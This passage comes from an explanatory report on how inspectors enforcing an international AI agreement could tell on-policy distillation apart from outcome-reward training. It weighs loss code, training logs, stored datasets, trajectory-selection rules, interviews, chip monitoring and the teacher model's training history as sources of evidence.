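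Large volumes of log-probabilities would be good evidence of distillation, but 430 would not be, because an ordinary reinforcement learning run that penalizes the student for drifting from a reference model also produces that many. There may also be no traffic between servers to observe, since LMSYS ran the student's sampling, the teacher's scoring and the training on the same eight GPUs.

The program's logs give more specific evidence than the hardware. In verl, `actor/distillation/loss` is the distillation loss and `actor/pg_loss` is the loss from task rewards. Hugging Face's trainer logs `jsd`, a measure of the gap between the student's and teacher's distributions. It also logs `rollout/score_s`, which is the number of seconds the teacher took to score an attempt, not a grade.

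### When the teacher finishes before training starts

An inspector who found no teacher running during training might conclude that the run wasn't distillation. Wu, Han and Cai (2026), in *Lightning OPD*, show why this would be a mistake. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes the student on a teacher's outputs.
2. The fine-tuned student responds to a set of prompts, and the same teacher scores every token once. The developer stores the prompts, the responses and the teacher's log-probabilities.
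3. The student trains on this dataset. At each update, the trainer reads the teacher's log-probability from storage and subtracts the current student's, which it computes afresh.

With an 8-billion-parameter student, this took 30 GPU hours instead of 120 and gave results comparable to ordinary OPD in math and coding. Wu and colleagues found that using one teacher for the fine-tuning and another for the scoring made results worse, so if a developer followed their advice, an inspector would find the same teacher recorded for both stages.

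During the third step, the student generates no text and no teacher is running, so the hardware activity would probably look like SFT. The signal is still the teacher score, but all the text was generated by the student before this stage began. *Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests the method on agents that search for information over many steps, again with stored trajectories. The training stage therefore need not leave records of live environments either. The student can do all its acting beforehand, and the records of that activity may belong to a separate, earlier job.

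In this case, the inspector would learn more from the stored data than from the machines. For the billing run, a Lightning OPD dataset would contain the student's 430 tokens and the teacher's log-probability for each. An SFT dataset would contain only a trajectory to copy, and a dataset for offline training on outcomes would have a single result for the whole run. The inspector would still need the loss code, because a dataset can include columns that the trainer never reads.

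### Which checks could establish the signal?

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have a Research Controls division develop ways to verify limits on AI research. A follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), catalogs 28 candidate mechanisms. It doesn't discuss how to distinguish one training signal from another, but some of the mechanisms would give an inspector the evidence to do so.

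| Mechanism | What an inspector could learn about the run | Could it establish the training signal? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of training code | How the program computes each update | Yes, if this is the code that ran |
| AI-assisted review of code, logs and documents | The same, along with settings and reasons for discarding trajectories | Yes, on the same condition |
| Records that inspectors can request | Code changes, workloads and the teacher's earlier training | Yes, if the records are complete |
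| Review of training data | Who wrote the tokens, and which scores came with them | Partly |
| Interviews and reports by staff | How the team chose trajectories and trained the teacher | They can describe it, but need support from records |
| Monitoring of chip use | When training took place, and on what scale | No |
| Evaluation of the finished model | Whether its abilities improved | No |

Under Scher's proposal for reviewing training, developers would submit all the code for runs on monitored clusters, or at least for runs above some size. He intends the review to detect new methods that came from prohibited research. The same code would show whether a test result enters the advantage. An automated reviewer could report only that finding and keep the rest of the program confidential. Scher notes that inspectors would also need to know that the right review took place each time and that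 the AI reviewer was capable enough.

The records an inspector would require include meeting notes, code changes and computing workloads. Requiring these records is easier than placing full-time auditors inside a company, but they provide weaker evidence. The company could keep a cryptographically signed ledger of its code for inspectors to audit later. For an on-policy distillation run, the ledger could show which version of the loss code existed on the day the run began.

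Interviews can fill gaps in the written record. Scher points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. An engineer could explain whether an unlabeled folder of trajectories contains all the student's attempts or only the successful ones. The inspector could then ask for the script that created the folder.

Staff may also need a protected way to report problems without waiting for an interview. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the inspecting and inspected sides agree in advance on what these reports may contain. Staff could describe a possible violation in general terms and provide information for further investigation, but could not hand over models, data or code outside a system that protects confidentiality. Under these rules, someone could still report that a team described as doing pure distillation was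 selecting trajectories by their test results.

Chip monitoring can help check whether a data center is running large-scale training. MIRI's *Summary* lists three methods: keeping activity logs for later audits, re-running some of the work on trusted hardware, and classifying workloads by power draw and bandwidth. Scher considers using similar classifiers to find restricted experiments. They could help separate training from inference, but he expects most realistic definitions of restricted research to be much harder to check with classifiers. Chip use might distinguish our SFT run from the other two, because it is the only one in which the student does no sampling. It probably would not distinguish OPD from outcome-reward training.

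An inspector could re-run part of a workload to support a code review. If the inspector runs the declared code on the stored data and gets the same updates, that is good evidence that the developer used this code. The inspector then has to read the code to find out what the training signal was.

A capability test provides even less specific evidence of how a model was trained. Scher suggests treating unexplained improvements as a reason to investigate, since measured performance can't show how a developer achieved it. A student model that solves more coding tasks than before may have learned from a teacher, from the results of tests run on its code, or from both.

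### Inspecting one declared recipe

The inspector's recipe closely resembles a public one from Thinking Machines. Thinking Machines' *Distillation* describes a student that works in sandboxed terminals for up to 10 turns. Each batch contains eight tasks, with four attempts at each. The company adapted the recipe from its reinforcement learning recipe for the same kind of task, and every task comes with a test script, `tests/test.sh`. But the distillation version replaces the function that grades attempts with `reward_fn=zero_reward`, so every attempt receives a reward of 0. The setting `kl_penalty_coef=1.0` sets the weight of the teacher's signal, and the loss ignores text from the environment.

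If a developer declares that it used this recipe with its own teacher, the inspector would ask for four kinds of records to classify the run.

| Record | Evidence that outcomes played no part | Evidence that they did |
|---|---|---|
| Loss code and full settings | The reward is always 0, and the teacher score is the only signal | Test results have a nonzero weight |
| Every input to the teacher | The teacher read only what the student had seen at that point | The teacher also read test results or errors from later in the attempt |
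| Rule for selecting trajectories | The trainer kept every attempt, or dropped some for unrelated reasons | The trainer used test results to decide which attempts to keep |
| Teacher's training history | The teacher learned only from demonstrations that nobody had filtered by success | The teacher learned similar tasks from outcome reward |

An inspector would check the loss code to see whether the student trained on test results. The test script isn't enough evidence, and the logs may contain results that had no effect on the updates, because the recipe also schedules an evaluation every five steps. The inspector would trace the reward from the function that produces it to the line that computes the advantage. If every attempt has a reward of 0, GRPO's outcome advantage is also 0. The code would also show the value of `kl_discount_factor`, the discount on later teacher scores, which matters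 under definitions that require learning from delayed effects.

Evaluation results can influence which model the developer releases even if they don't contribute to any update. For example, the developer might save a checkpoint every five steps and release the one that passed the most tests. The inspector would therefore need the rule for choosing a checkpoint as well as the loss code.

The settings might name the teacher without including the prompts it received, so the inspector would compare the text sent to the teacher with the student's state at each turn. For the billing agent's edit on turn 2, the teacher should have received the bug report and the file's contents, but not the undefined-name error from turn 3. If its input includes that error, information about the outcome reached the student through the teacher, even with a reward of 0.

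An inspector can make a simple check when the student and teacher are the same model, as in Thinking Machines' published example. If both start with the same weights and read the same text, their probabilities match and the student has almost nothing to learn. NVIDIA's reference recipe uses identical models this way to test the software, and the company says the loss stays near zero. A developer that reports a large improvement from such a run must have changed something, such as the teacher's checkpoint or its prompt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes a prompt change in Cursor's Composer 2.5, where the teacher's context includes a hint about the desired behavior. The inspector would need to know where such a hint came from, because a developer could write it before the student's attempt or base it on the result.

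A batch in this recipe has 32 attempts. Suppose 11 pass the tests and only those reach the trainer. The loss code would be the same as in a run that used all 32, so to identify the selection rule, the inspector would need to count attempts before and after selection and find out why each missing one was dropped. Hugging Face's asynchronous trainer keeps separate counts of samples that were too old or too long, both reasons unrelated to test results.

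Even a length limit can partly select attempts by success. Zhou, Hu and colleagues found that correct answers in their image-understanding task were longer on average than incorrect ones, so dropping long responses would remove correct answers more often. For an agent that tends to loop when it fails, the same rule would mostly remove failures. The effect is usually weaker than that of a test-based filter, but the selection records should include the rule and the number of attempts it removed.

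An inspector would also need the teacher's training records, because the first three kinds of records describe only the student's run and can't show whether the teacher learned its skill from reward. In an LMSYS experiment, the teacher had learned through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to solve math problems in about 6,200 tokens. The student was the same model before that training and used about 18,700 tokens. During distillation, the task reward was 0. The student's responses became much shorter after the first update, and later batches mostly averaged between 5,500 and 6,700 tokens. Its score on new problems rose from 84.6% to 89.5%, slightly above the teacher's 88.7%. An inspector who had only the distillation records would find no outcome reward, although the shorter reasoning came from a teacher that had trained on one.

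For a declared coding run, the inspector would ask for the exact teacher checkpoint and the recipe for every stage that produced it. If the developer trained the teacher itself, it should have those records. If the developer downloaded the teacher, it may have only the model's name and version, and the inspector would have to rely on what the teacher's publisher disclosed.
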